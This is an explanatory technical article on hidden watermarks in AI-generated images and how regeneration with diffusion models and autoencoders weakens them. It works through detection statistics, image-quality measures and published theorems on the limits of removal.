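# Hidden watermarks in AI-generated images and their robustness to regeneration by generative models

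## How a hidden watermark is put into an image and read out

A hidden watermark is a signal in an image that people do not notice but a matching detector can find. Companies that run image generators put these signals in the pictures they generate so that a platform, a newsroom or the company itself can later establish where a picture came from. The name goes back to thirteenth-century Italy, where wires in the papermaker's mould thinned the wet sheet and left a mark visible against the light. Digital versions appeared in the early 1990s to guard against copying. Interest revived in the 2020s, largely because of generative models, according to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025).

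A hidden watermark is part of the picture itself, so it must survive whatever people do to the picture. That now includes regeneration, which means rebuilding an image with a generative model so that it looks the same or nearly the same. A company could instead attach a signed note to the image file or print a logo in the corner, but re-uploading the picture or taking a screenshot often strips the note, and free software can easily crop out the logo or paint over it.

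### Embedder, detector and key

An embedder writes the signal and a detector looks for it. In between, people save the image, shrink it and post it, and each step may disturb the signal. In most recent systems both embedder and detector are neural networks. The embedder takes an image and a string of bits, the payload, and computes a faint pattern as large as the image, which it adds to the pixels:

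marked image = original image + α × pattern

The number α sets the strength of the mark. The detector receives only the marked image, without the original, and estimates each bit. Engineers train the two networks together, often with simulated damage such as compression between them so that the mark survives it (robust training). No one designs the resulting pattern by hand, and it differs from one image to the next.

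A payload can identify the generator, its version or the customer who used it. Some watermarks carry no payload, so a detector can only check whether they are present.

The detector also needs a secret. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines a watermark as a function of the image and auxiliary information, such as a secret key, and a detector as a function that takes an image and the same information and returns yes or no. Fernandez points out that when the detector is a neural network, its trained weights serve as the key. Anyone who obtains these weights can remove the watermark with less damage to the image, or add it to a photograph that no AI produced. Companies therefore have good reason to keep detectors private. A detector that anyone could run would be more useful for checking images, but Fernandez finds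 very few public schemes that are secure.

### Marks added afterwards and marks made during generation

Post-hoc methods add a watermark to an image after a generator has finished it. *StegaStamp* (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2019) embeds 100 bits that can be read with a camera from a printed photograph. Google's SynthID also works on finished images (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, *SynthID-Image*, 2025).

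A generator adds an in-generation watermark as it makes the image. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) retrains the last stage of a generator so that every picture it makes carries the same 48 bits. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) uses an initial-noise watermark, which is a pattern placed in the random noise from which the generator starts.

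Whether to add the mark during generation or afterwards depends a good deal on who runs the generator. If a company releases its model openly, users can skip a separate watermarking step, which is one reason Fernandez and colleagues gave for building the mark into the model's weights. Google, by contrast, has many generators, replaces them often and controls what happens to an image right after generation, so one post-hoc embedder can serve them all. Gowal and colleagues argue that in-generation marks would force a company to run a separate detector for each model or train a combined one. They concede that a post-hoc mark always alters a finished picture and adds computing time. But they expect detectors to run orders of magnitude more often than embedders, so detection speed matters more, and some in-generation schemes are slow to read.

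### Detection as a statistical test

This kind of neural detector outputs a string of bits for any image, watermarked or not, so the string is evidence of a watermark only if it matches the expected payload in more bits than would be likely by chance.

Take a payload of 32 bits. If the image carries no watermark, each bit the detector reads should match the payload about half the time, like a coin toss, so around 16 bits will match. Sometimes more will. There are 2³², or roughly 4.3 billion, possible strings, and about 43 million of them agree with a given payload in 23 or more places. That is 1.0% of the total. A detector that reports a watermark whenever at least 23 bits match, the rule that Zhao and colleagues use, will therefore be wrong about 1% of unmarked images. This share is the false positive rate. For a payload of k bits and a threshold of t matches the formula is:

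false positive rate = (1/2ᵏ) × the sum of C(k, i) for i from t to k

Here C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of k.

A detector can find a watermark even when some of its bits are misread. A threshold of 23 matching bits out of 32 requires a bit accuracy (the share of payload bits read correctly) of 72%, where guessing gives 50%. Lowering the threshold to 22 lets the detector find more damaged watermarks, but it then flags 2.5% of unmarked images. Raising it to 24 reduces this false positive rate to 0.35%, but the detector misses more damaged watermarks. A detection rate, the share of marked images that the detector finds, is therefore hard to interpret without the false positive rate.

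A false positive rate of 1% may be acceptable in a laboratory comparison, but it is too high for a large platform. On a billion unmarked images a day, it would produce 10 million false reports. Fernandez notes that even at a rate of one in a thousand, a service of Facebook's size would face millions of false detections daily. The proportion of marked images also matters. If one image in a hundred carries the watermark and the detector finds every one, about half of its reports would still be wrong at a 1% false positive rate.

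A lower false positive rate requires more bits to survive. To stay below one false positive in a million, a 32-bit payload needs 30 matches, or 94% of its bits. The 48-bit payload used by Fernandez and colleagues needs 41, or 85%, so it tolerates more damage. Identifying which of 1,000 users made an image removes some of that tolerance. Each user has a different payload, which creates 1,000 chances of an accidental match and raises the threshold to 44.

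All these figures assume that the bits read from unmarked images behave like fair coin flips, which is only approximately true. Fernandez and colleagues found that one bit in their detector came out as 1 on 95% of unmarked images. After a statistical correction, the most biased bit still came out as 1 on 68% of them. They then ran the corrected detector on 1.4 million unmarked photographs, and the false positive rate followed the formula closely, falling slightly below it at the strictest thresholds. This supports using the formula for their detector but doesn't show that it holds for others. Gowal and colleagues avoid the coin-flip assumption by setting the threshold from large collections of real images.

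### Invisibility, payload and robustness

A watermark designer wants a mark that is invisible, carries many bits and survives heavy alteration of the image. Improving one of these properties usually weakens the others. If visibility did not matter, a robust mark with a large payload would be trivial to make.

The usual measure of faintness is PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which compares two images pixel by pixel and gives a result in decibels. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1:

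PSNR = −10 × log₁₀(average squared difference)

Higher means closer. At 40 dB the typical pixel is off by 1% of the full range, and at 20 dB by 10%.

Tancik and colleagues measured how payload size affects image quality. They trained four versions of StegaStamp with different payloads, tuned each until it read at least 95% of its bits correctly, and compared the marked and original versions of 500 images. The last column converts their PSNR values into a typical pixel error.

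| Payload | PSNR | Typical pixel error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | 29.88 dB | 3.2% |
| 100 bits | 28.50 dB | 3.8% |
| 150 bits | 26.47 dB | 4.7% |
| 200 bits | 21.79 dB | 8.1% |

They chose a 100-bit watermark because the damage to the image was much easier to see at 150 and 200 bits. Error correction takes up some of these bits, leaving 56 for the message.

PSNR is a rough guide to what people notice, because it counts an error in a clear sky the same as one in foliage, where the eye would miss it. The Stable Signature images average only about 30 dB against the same pictures from the unmarked generator, yet Fernandez and colleagues report that the difference is very hard to see, because the mark sits mostly in textured areas. Conversely, two post-hoc watermarks with strong computed scores, VideoSeal 0.0 and TrustMark-Q, did poorly when Gowal and colleagues asked people to look for flaws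 in marked and unmarked images. StegaStamp did worst, and its visibility probably explains part of its unusual robustness. A pixel comparison hardly makes sense for Tree-Ring, because changing the starting noise changes the layout of the scene, so there is no unmarked original to compare against.

### Autoencoders and diffusion models

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a code, called a latent, and rebuilds the image from it. Fernandez and colleagues use one whose latent has one-eighth of the image's width and height, so a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid. The latent cannot hold every detail exactly, so the decoder, the half of the network that rebuilds the image, fills in fine texture typical of the many images it was trained on.

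A diffusion model is a generator that turns noise into an image step by step. To train one, engineers take a picture and mix random noise into it:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

The picture is nearly clean when a is close to 1 and almost all noise when a is close to 0. The network learns to estimate the noise in the mixture. To make a new image, a program starts with pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes some of it, and repeats until a clean picture is left. A text prompt usually steers the result. Many generators run these steps on latents, which are smaller and take less computation, and then use the autoencoder's decoder to turn the final latent into pixels. Stable Signature retrains that decoder. Tree-Ring's detector depends on inversion, which runs the steps backwards from a finished image to estimate its starting noise.

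The process can also start from a finished picture mixed with a moderate amount of noise, rather than from pure noise. The model then removes the noise. Enough of the picture remains to guide the model, so the output shows the same face or street. But the exact pixel values under the noise are lost, and the model fills in plausible new ones.

### Keeping pixels and drawing new ones

Ordinary edits compute the new image from the existing pixel values by a fixed rule. Cropping removes part of the picture and leaves the rest unchanged, blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, and JPEG compression rounds off the fine variation within small blocks. These edits can badly damage a watermark, but a pattern spread over the whole image usually survives in weakened form. In the Stable Signature tests, the detector read 99% of the bits correctly from untouched images, 95% after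 a crop that kept a tenth of the picture, and 88% after heavy JPEG compression. For a 48-bit payload, 88% is about 42 bits, one more than the threshold for a false positive rate of one in a million, so many individual images can be close to the threshold even when the average bit accuracy seems high.

Zhao and colleagues describe regeneration as a destructive step, in which noise removes fine detail, followed by a constructive step, in which a generative model adds detail back. The new pixels are generated to suit the picture, not to match the old ones. A watermark too faint to notice contributes almost nothing to what the picture shows, so the model is unlikely to restore it. A watermark that shapes the layout of the scene is more likely to survive, because a faithful regeneration has to keep that layout.

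## What regeneration does to an image, step by step

Someone runs a generated picture of a lighthouse under a cloudy sky, with a faint post-hoc watermark spread across it, through a latent diffusion model. The encoder turns the picture into a latent, the program mixes noise into the latent, the model removes the noise, and the decoder turns the result back into pixels. The new picture shows the same lighthouse and clouds, but the detector may no longer find the watermark.

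Zhao and colleagues write the whole operation in one line:

x̂ = A(φ(x_w) + noise)

- x_w is the marked image, a list of n numbers (three colour values for each pixel).
- φ (phi) is the embedding function, which turns those n numbers into d numbers. It can be an encoder, or it can leave the pixels as they are, in which case d equals n.
- The noise consists of d independent random numbers, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ.
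- A is the regeneration function, which turns the noisy numbers back into an image. In a latent diffusion model it covers both the removal of the noise and the decoding.
- x̂ (x-hat) is the regenerated image.

The formula contains no key, payload or detector, so the operation requires no knowledge of the watermark. The operation also has uses unrelated to watermarks. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) used it to turn rough strokes of colour into realistic pictures. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used it to clean images altered imperceptibly to fool a classifier.

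### Encoding and adding noise

Most of the data in a digital image describes detail that people do not notice. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind the generator Stable Diffusion, describes an autoencoder built to drop that detail so that the diffusion model could work mainly on content. The lighthouse picture consists of 786,432 numbers, and its latent in early versions of Stable Diffusion has 16,384, one forty-eighth as many. This smaller code keeps the shapes, the colours and the general character of the textures, but it loses much of a hidden watermark, which is also detail that people do not notice.

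Zhao and colleagues illustrate the loss with a simplified encoder that projects every image onto a d-dimensional space containing all natural images, so a natural image passes through unchanged. A watermark that looks like random noise has its energy spread equally across all n dimensions. The projection keeps only the part in the d-dimensional space, so the watermark's energy falls to d/n of its original value. With the numbers above, that is 1/48, which reduces the watermark's overall size to about a seventh.

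Real encoders are more complex than this and may not shrink a mark. Certain tiny patterns produce large changes inside a neural network, and a watermark that matched one would come out of the encoder stronger. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but the encoder substantially shrank the watermarks they tested. StegaStamp, the most visible of them, left by far the largest trace in the latent.

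The program then adds noise, which hides small differences under larger random ones. Nie and colleagues prove that the statistical gap between altered and unaltered images can only shrink as the noise increases. Their proof applies to any two sets of images, so noise also reduces the difference between pictures of a lighthouse and pictures of a church tower. The lighthouse survives more noise than a small alteration does because it is larger. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that broad variation in natural images is much stronger than fine variation, so noise hides the finest detail first and the overall shapes last. A stretch of sky, for example, has roughly the same brightness across many latent values, and averaging 100 of them cuts the random error to a tenth.

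Noise alone often fails to defeat a detector, because a watermark is spread widely across the image and a detector designed to look for its pattern can average over the whole image. *WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of ways to damage watermarks, added noise to the pixels of marked images without removing it afterwards. The Stable Signature detector still found 87% of them on average, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

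### Removing the noise and decoding

The diffusion model also has to recover a signal from noise, but without the key it can use only what it learned from its training images. Training penalises the squared error of the model's noise estimate, and the estimate with the lowest expected error corresponds to an average over all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one. Nearly every image that fits a pale vertical shape against a grey background has a tower in that place, so the model restores a tower. But the model's training gives it no basis for predicting whether the watermark made a given point slightly too bright or slightly too dark. These equally likely possibilities cancel in the average, so the model subtracts what remains of the pattern along with the noise.

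An average over many images would look blurred. The model avoids this by working in small steps, each of which adds a little detail and narrows the options for the next. By the end, the stone has a clear grain and the clouds have clear edges, but their exact pixel values differ from those in the watermarked image.

The decoder adds the final texture. Rombach and colleagues trained theirs partly against a second network that scored small patches for realism, which favours natural-looking texture over blur. The choice of decoder matters a great deal for Stable Signature, because its watermark comes from a retrained decoder. An and colleagues point out that regeneration replaces that decoder with a different one, which produces texture without the mark.

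Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*, tested which parts of an image survive generative editing by adding ring-shaped patterns at low, middle or high frequencies. Low frequencies are the broad, gradual variation in an image, and high frequencies are its fine detail. They applied several generative editing methods to each image with and without the pattern and measured how much of the difference remained. Averaged over 1,000 images, the middle- and high-frequency patterns mostly disappeared, while the low-frequency ones stayed largely intact. A watermark in fine texture is therefore unlikely to survive regeneration, although it is easiest to hide there.

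### Denoisers and autoencoders

Regeneration can be done without a diffusion model. In the simplest version, φ leaves the pixels unchanged, the program adds noise to them directly, and A is an ordinary denoiser. Older denoisers rely on simple regularities, for instance that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and that patches of an image tend to recur. They can smooth away a weak watermark, but they contain little information about what stone or cloud looks like, so they cannot replace the watermark with convincing texture.

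Another version uses an autoencoder without any added noise. The usual kind, a variational autoencoder, still introduces a little randomness, because its encoder outputs a range for each latent value and picks a number from it, but most of the damage to the watermark comes from the compression. Fernandez found that one autoencoder erased the Stable Signature mark while keeping the PSNR above 29 dB, a typical pixel error of less than 4%. He attributes this to the autoencoder changing the image in exactly the frequency band that holds the mark. A stronger mark can survive the same treatment, as StegaStamp did in tests by An and colleagues.

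Learned image compression works the same way, except that engineers train the encoder and decoder to store pictures in as few bits as possible. *ONRW* (2026), which also proposes a watermark, tested several watermarks against seven such compressors. Stronger compression led to clearly more reading errors for Stable Signature and others. Zhao and colleagues found that learned compressors scored better on PSNR than diffusion models, but their output looked blurrier.

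An autoencoder also loses information during ordinary image editing. Most current image generators contain an autoencoder, and *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?* (2026) notes that it does not reproduce its input exactly. Editing a picture with such a generator sends the whole picture through the encoder and decoder, including the parts the user meant to leave alone.

### Strength as a dial

Diffusion adds a control that a plain autoencoder lacks. Regeneration strength is how much of the input the program replaces with noise before the model rebuilds it. In the mixing rule for diffusion models, the image has weight √a and the noise has weight √(1 − a). Dividing both by √a gives the noise level in the regeneration formula:

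σ = √((1 − a)/a)

If the latent values have a typical size of 1, the noise is half as strong as the picture at a = 0.8, equally strong at a = 0.5 and twice as strong at a = 0.2.

When a is 1, there is no noise for the model to remove. The picture comes back unchanged, except for small changes from the encoder and decoder if the model is a latent one, and the detector works as before. When a is 0, the input has no influence on the output, so the model produces an unrelated picture without the watermark or the lighthouse.

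In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) studied the range between these ends by adding varying amounts of noise to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted by subject, and having a diffusion model rebuild them. At low strength, only fine details changed, such as the eyes of a leopard. Roughly halfway through the noising process, the subject changed abruptly. The leopard became a wolf, then at higher strength a butterfly. Yet some smaller features survived even when the subject changed. The wolf's eyes, nose and ears were like the leopard's, and the butterfly had the leopard's colours and black spots. Sclocchi and colleagues confirmed the pattern on 10,000 images by comparing the originals with the rebuilt versions at each layer of an image classifier.

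Their model worked directly on pixels and received no description of the picture, so the halfway point may not apply to other generators. More important for watermarks, fine detail begins to change well before the subject does, so a faint mark can disappear while the picture still looks the same. Zhao and colleagues compare the size of the mark with the size of the noise to prove a limit on how well any detector can perform.

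Removing a stronger watermark requires more noise, but too much noise damages the image. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Image Watermarks are Removable Using Controllable Regeneration from Clean Noise*, explain that strong watermarks survive a small number of noise steps, while adding more steps lowers the image's quality and changes its content. Their method instead starts from fresh noise and uses the watermarked image only as a guide. *WaTeRFlow* (2025) likewise reports that large amounts of noise suppress watermarks but severely degrade the image, and suggests that such an attack is probably impractical.

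Nie and colleagues faced the same trade-off in cleaning altered images. They derived an upper limit on how far the rebuilt image can be from the clean one. This limit is the size of the original alteration plus two terms that start at zero and grow with the noise. The alterations they wanted to remove were small, so moderate noise was usually enough.

### Repeated passes

Someone can regenerate a picture several times instead of increasing the strength. An and colleagues call this rinsing. Each pass adds fresh noise and discards a little more of the original detail. For Tree-Ring, the average detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% was 61% after one pass, 51% after two and 44% after four. Image quality also fell, slightly after the second pass and markedly after the fourth.

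*On the Information-Theoretic Limits of Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators* (Jeon, Lee and Lim, 2026) analyses repeated regeneration mathematically for marks placed in a generator's latent. In its simplified model, each round reduces the payload that even an ideal detector could recover, but every output remains statistically typical of the generator, so the image can lose its mark without looking unusual.

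A regenerated image can be a typical output of the model without being faithful to the input, and in practice both fidelity and quality decline. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) regenerated images up to 50 times and found that they became less and less correlated with the originals, though the paper's own initial-noise watermark remained detectable at a high rate. The autoencoder alone also causes drift. *Déjà-VAE* (Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2026) encoded and decoded 179 images 25 times without added noise or edits. With the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, PSNR fell by 12.5 dB between the fifth cycle and the twenty-fifth, which means the typical pixel error roughly quadrupled.

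Libman and colleagues avoided this drift by modifying existing autoencoders, without retraining them, so that a picture changes on the first cycle and then stays almost exactly the same. After the first cycle through such an autoencoder, further cycles would do hardly any additional damage to a watermark.

### Compression and blur

Like the encoding step, JPEG compression discards detail, but it keeps a rounded version of the marked picture, so part of the watermark stays in the file. Removing the rest takes coarser rounding, which eventually causes visible blocks and smeared edges, though very fragile watermarks fail before that point.

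Lu and colleagues found that some kinds of blur, such as pixelation and the blur of an unfocused lens, remove high frequencies and preserve low ones much as generative editing does, while JPEG does not. But blur leaves the loss visible, whereas a generative model covers it with new texture.

An and colleagues combined several measures of image quality into one damage score, on which roughly a tenth of all altered images score above 0.9. For Stable Signature, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, JPEG compression left an average of 79% of the marks detectable, with a damage score of 0.28. One diffusion pass did similar damage, 0.30, but left only 0.1% detectable, which is no more than the detector would report on unmarked images. Blur also removed the mark completely, but with a damage score of 1.20. These averages depend on the range of settings tested, and the ranking of the attacks changes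 with the watermark. For StegaStamp, blur lowered detection to 41% and a single diffusion pass lowered it only to 94%, though blur again did more damage, about 1.2 against 0.33.

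## The proof that faint pixel watermarks can be removed

When a detector fails on a regenerated image, the watermark may be gone, or enough of it may remain for a better detector to find. Tests cannot settle which is true, because they cover only existing detectors. In 2023 Zhao and colleagues posted a theorem that applies to every possible detector, and they presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. The theorem limits the detection rate after regeneration based on how far the watermark moves the image's latent and how much noise regeneration adds.

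### The theorem

At a false positive rate of ε, any detector must miss at least this share of the marked images:

share missed ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) − LΔ/σ)

- ε (epsilon) is the false positive rate, counted on unmarked images that went through the same regeneration.
- Δ (delta) is the largest distance by which the watermark moves an image. To measure the distance for one image, subtract the original from the marked version, square the difference at each of the n numbers, add up the squares and take the square root.
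- L is the largest factor by which the encoder stretches that distance. If two versions of a picture are 10 apart in pixels and 5 apart in the latent, the factor is 0.5. If the program adds noise directly to the pixels, L is 1.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, as in the regeneration formula.
- Φ (capital phi, unrelated to the encoder φ) gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of the curve lies below 2.33.

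The watermark affects the result only through LΔ/σ, its size in the latent relative to the noise. The formula does not include the payload, the key or the detector's design, so the limit also applies to watermarks not yet invented. It applies even to a detector that has the secret key, unlimited computing power and the unmarked original.

A detector built to recognise traces of regeneration would flag nearly every regenerated image that once had a watermark. But it would flag regenerated images that never had one just as often, and the theorem's definition of ε counts those as false positives.

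### Two overlapping bell curves

Suppose someone regenerates either the marked or the unmarked version of the lighthouse picture, then uses a detector to guess which it was. The encoder maps the two versions to points in the latent space that are at most LΔ apart. Adding noise turns each point into a cloud of possible positions, and both clouds have the same shape and spread, σ.

The clouds have thousands of dimensions, but they differ only along the straight line through their centres, so only a point's position along that line helps show which cloud it came from. After division by σ, this position follows a bell curve centred on 0 for the unmarked cloud and the same curve shifted by at most LΔ/σ for the marked cloud.

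The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, shows that the best possible test in this case is to choose a cut-off and call everything above it marked. For a false positive rate of 1%, the cut-off is 2.33. The test misses the marked images in the part of the shifted curve below the cut-off, which are a fraction Φ(2.33 − LΔ/σ) of all marked images.

This test uses the noisy latent, whereas a real detector has only the finished picture. The last step of the proof shows that the finished picture cannot be more informative than the noisy latent. If some detector did better on finished pictures, anyone could remove the noise from the latent, decode it and apply that detector. This procedure would be a test on the noisy latent that beats the best possible one, which is a contradiction.

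Zhao and colleagues took this argument from differential privacy, a field in which statisticians add noise to published results so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's record was in the data. Here the watermark takes the place of the record. Several steps of the proof have σ² where σ belongs, but the theorem itself has the right form.

### Working the numbers

Zhao and colleagues plot the limit for DwtDctSvd, an older watermark built from standard signal-processing steps, with L = 1 and σ = 1.16Δ. The ratio LΔ/σ is 0.86. Subtracting it from 2.33 gives 1.46, and 93% of a bell curve lies below 1.46. A detector with 1% false positives can therefore find at most 7% of the marked images. The DwtDctSvd detector did worse than this limit on 500 photographs.

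If the mark is twice as strong and the noise stays the same, the ratio is 1.72 and the limit rises to 27%. The table gives the highest possible detection rate for several ratios and false positive rates.

| LΔ/σ | 1% false positives | 0.1% | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 7% | 1.3% | 0.005% |
| 1.72 | 27% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 75% | 46% | 4% |
| 4 | 95% | 82% | 23% |

At a ratio of 4 and a false positive rate of 1%, the theorem barely limits detection, since it allows a detector to find up to 95% of the marks. A real detector may still find none. At the same ratio, a large platform that can tolerate only one false positive in a million can find at most 23% of the marks.

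### Image quality

Enough noise will hide any watermark, so a useful theorem about removal also has to cover how much the picture changes. Zhao and colleagues prove a second result that does this. Suppose that a program adds noise to the latent of an unmarked picture, a model rebuilds the picture, and the result is within a distance ξ (xi) of the original in all but a share δ of attempts. If the program treats the marked version in the same way, the result is within the same distance of the unmarked original in all but a somewhat larger share of attempts.

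The proof reuses the first theorem, because a check that flags any output further than ξ from the original is a kind of detector. It flags a share δ of regenerated unmarked pictures, and the first theorem limits how much more often it can flag marked ones, so the numbers are the same as before. With a ratio of 0.86, a failure rate of 1% on unmarked pictures becomes at most 7% on marked ones. With a ratio of 4 it could reach 95%, so the quality guarantee stops being useful at the same point as the removal guarantee.

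The theorem assumes that the denoiser works well on unmarked pictures at the chosen noise level, and it does not specify how small ξ is. Statisticians have proved that the average squared error of total variation denoising, an older method, shrinks as the number of pixels grows. Neural denoisers usually have no such guarantee, so someone has to measure how well they rebuild each picture.

Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, used a pixel-space diffusion model to regenerate images marked with one of seven watermarks, then compared each result with its watermarked input. For six of the watermarks, the PSNR values at any given regeneration strength were within 0.8 dB of one another. They were around 30 dB at the lowest strength tested and 24 dB at the highest, which correspond to typical pixel errors of about 3% and 6%. This fits the theorem well, because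 the quality depended on the noise and the denoiser and hardly at all on the watermark. Images with the seventh watermark, Tree-Ring, came from a generator and lost somewhat less quality.

The distance can be large in practice. In an example from *MetaSeal* (2025), which proposes a watermark containing a cryptographic signature, the marked picture had a PSNR of 35.6 dB against the unmarked original. Regeneration made the signature unreadable but lowered the PSNR to 23.2 dB, a typical pixel error of 7%. Such a picture may still look good, but it is less useful to anyone who needs the original pixels, for example to read small print.

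### How faint a mark has to be

The theorem covers watermarks that are small in pixel distance, Δ. This distance adds up over the whole image, so a mark that nobody can see at any one point may still have a large Δ. For example, a watermark at 40 dB changes the typical pixel value by 1%. A 512 by 512 colour picture has 786,432 pixel values, so Δ is about 0.01 × √786,432, or 8.9.

Now suppose the program adds noise directly to the pixels, so that L is 1. Bringing the ratio down to 0.86 takes noise with a standard deviation of about 10, which is ten times the range from black to white. Only the broadest areas of light and dark would survive, and no denoiser could recover the lighthouse from them. Even a ratio of 4, at which the proof guarantees almost nothing, takes a standard deviation of more than twice that range. So with pixel noise, the proof gives a strong guarantee against a typical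 watermark only when the noise also destroys the picture.

An encoder can help by shrinking the mark, but only if it shrinks it a great deal. For a latent of 16,384 values with a typical size of 1, and noise half as strong as the picture, a ratio of 0.86 requires the marked and unmarked latents to be no more than 0.43 apart. If that difference is spread evenly, each value changes by at most about 0.3%.

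Real detectors fail with far less noise than this. The theorem covers even an ideal detector, which knows both latents exactly and can add up tiny differences over all 16,384 values. A real detector has no original to compare against, so it must separate the mark from the picture as well as from the noise, and it has usually had no training on regenerated images. Where LΔ/σ is large, a failed test therefore shows only that the detector used in that test missed the mark, and a better detector might still find it.

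Some watermarks make large changes to an image's pixels. Tree-Ring changes the layout of the scene, and Saberi and colleagues measured an average pixel distance of 118 between its marked and unmarked pictures, against 4 to 7 for four fainter watermarks. Zhao and colleagues recommend such watermarks as an alternative, and call them semantic because they preserve what a picture shows but not its pixels. Saberi and colleagues are less optimistic. They defeated Tree-Ring with a different attack, training a substitute detector on marked and unmarked pictures and then altering images to fool it.

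### The encoder's effect on the mark

L is easy to find for simple operations. Some early watermarks hide their bits in the last binary digit of each pixel value. Rounding that digit away makes the marked and unmarked versions identical, so L is 0 and the mark is gone before the program adds any noise.

Nobody knows L in advance for a neural encoder. Anyone with the original and watermarked versions of a picture can measure the stretch by running both through the encoder, but the result holds only for that picture and watermark. Zhao and colleagues believe that a general upper limit exists for such encoders, but expect that it may be far above 1 and too loose to be useful, because neural networks magnify some tiny patterns.

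Saberi and colleagues measured average distances for six watermarks, using an autoencoder of a type common in latent diffusion. The last column shows the latent distance divided by the pixel distance.

| Watermark | Pixel distance | Latent distance | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | 4.19 | 8.47 | 2.0 |
| DwtDctSvd | 5.54 | 6.67 | 1.2 |
| DwtDct | 5.59 | 5.47 | 1.0 |
| WatermarkDM | 7.26 | 13.84 | 1.9 |
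| StegaStamp | 17.40 | 118.17 | 6.8 |
| Tree-Ring | 117.58 | 52.81 | 0.4 |

Most of these marks grew in the latent, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that their encoder shrank every watermark they tried. The two results are compatible because the scale of a latent is arbitrary. Multiplying every latent value by ten would make L ten times larger, but the same regeneration strength would also add ten times as much noise. A stretch above 1 therefore does not prove that a mark will survive. Comparing watermarks under one encoder is more informative, and StegaStamp's stretch is more than three times that of any other mark in the table.

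A designer could choose a pattern that a particular encoder magnifies. Zhao and colleagues point out that this would not make the mark any harder to remove by adding noise to the pixels, where L is always 1. A different encoder might also magnify the pattern less.

The theorem does not cover plain autoencoders, although they often remove watermarks in practice. The proof needs the noise added to the marked and unmarked pictures to have the same spread, but a variational autoencoder sets the amount of noise separately for each picture. Zhao and colleagues give an extreme example in which the encoder adds noise to the unmarked version and none to the marked one, so the amount of noise would reveal which was which. The theorem does apply if a fixed amount of noise is added to the picture or its latent.

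An autoencoder that adds no noise has no such guarantee either. Unless the encoder maps both versions to the same point, an ideal detector could tell the two latents apart with certainty. The same is true of other removal methods without randomness, such as rounding pixel values more coarsely. These methods may work well against existing detectors, but the proof does not cover them.

### A limit on misses and false alarms together

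Saberi and colleagues proved a closely related limit at about the same time. They call regeneration with a diffusion model "diffusion purification", after the method that Nie and colleagues used to clean altered images. Their theorem concerns the share of marked images that a detector misses plus the share of unmarked images that it wrongly flags, with both groups regenerated:

misses + false alarms ≥ 1 − erf(√a × W / (2√2 × √(1 − a)))

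Here a is the picture's weight in the mixing rule for diffusion models, and erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. W is the Wasserstein distance between the marked and unmarked images, which is the smallest average distance within pairs that can be achieved by pairing every unmarked image with a marked one.

The proof uses the same reasoning. Noise makes the two groups overlap, and no denoiser can separate them again. The formula describes the same pair of bell curves. With σ = √((1 − a)/a), the right-hand side equals the smallest total error any test can achieve when distinguishing two curves whose centres are W/σ standard deviations apart. The total error is at least 67% when W/σ is 0.86, 39% when it is 1.72, and 5% when it is 4.

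The two theorems differ mainly in how they measure the watermark. Δ is a maximum, so one heavily marked image can weaken the guarantee, while W is an average over a collection. W also does not require each marked image to have an unmarked counterpart, so it suits watermarks such as Tree-Ring, although the distance for Tree-Ring is so large that the theorem sets no meaningful limit. When the noise is added to the latents instead of the pixels, the theorem uses the distance between the marked and unmarked latents.

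However, a limit on total error is weaker at the low false positive rates that matter in practice. With a ratio of 0.86 and a 1% false positive rate, it guarantees that a detector misses at least 66% of marked images. The theorem of Zhao and colleagues guarantees at least 93%, because it covers the whole trade-off between false positives and missed images, not just the point where the sum of the two error rates is smallest.

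Both limits are far from the test results. RivaGAN, a neural post-hoc watermark, has the smallest pixel distance in the table above, so the theorem should be at its strongest there. At a moderate strength, the noise schedule that Saberi and colleagues use to illustrate their theorem guarantees a total error of only about 0.2% for this distance. In their tests at that strength, the RivaGAN detector scored a marked image higher than an unmarked one only 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The guaranteed error could be somewhat higher than 0.2%, because the true Wasserstein distance may be smaller than the average distance between matching pictures, but the proof still explains only a small part of the detector's failure.

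The theorem is more useful as a guide to which watermarks are harder to remove. Saberi and colleagues found that watermarks with a larger pixel distance from the original image tended to survive regeneration better, as the theorem predicts. It also helps to explain why adding noise to the pixels worked reasonably well against StegaStamp, whose watermarked images are far from the originals in the latent space but fairly close in pixels. However, the noise worked only at strengths that could leave visible flaws.

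### Later theory

*On the Information-Theoretic Fragility of Robust Watermarking under Diffusion Editing* (2025) restates the problem in terms of information. Under its assumptions, a regenerated image carries no more information about the payload than the picture's high-level content does, so a watermark that leaves that content unchanged leaves almost no information for a decoder to recover. The paper's theorem covers the limit of very strong noise, where the best decoder can only guess. The picture is also lost at that limit, so the theorem does not tighten the earlier results, which give a figure for any amount of noise.

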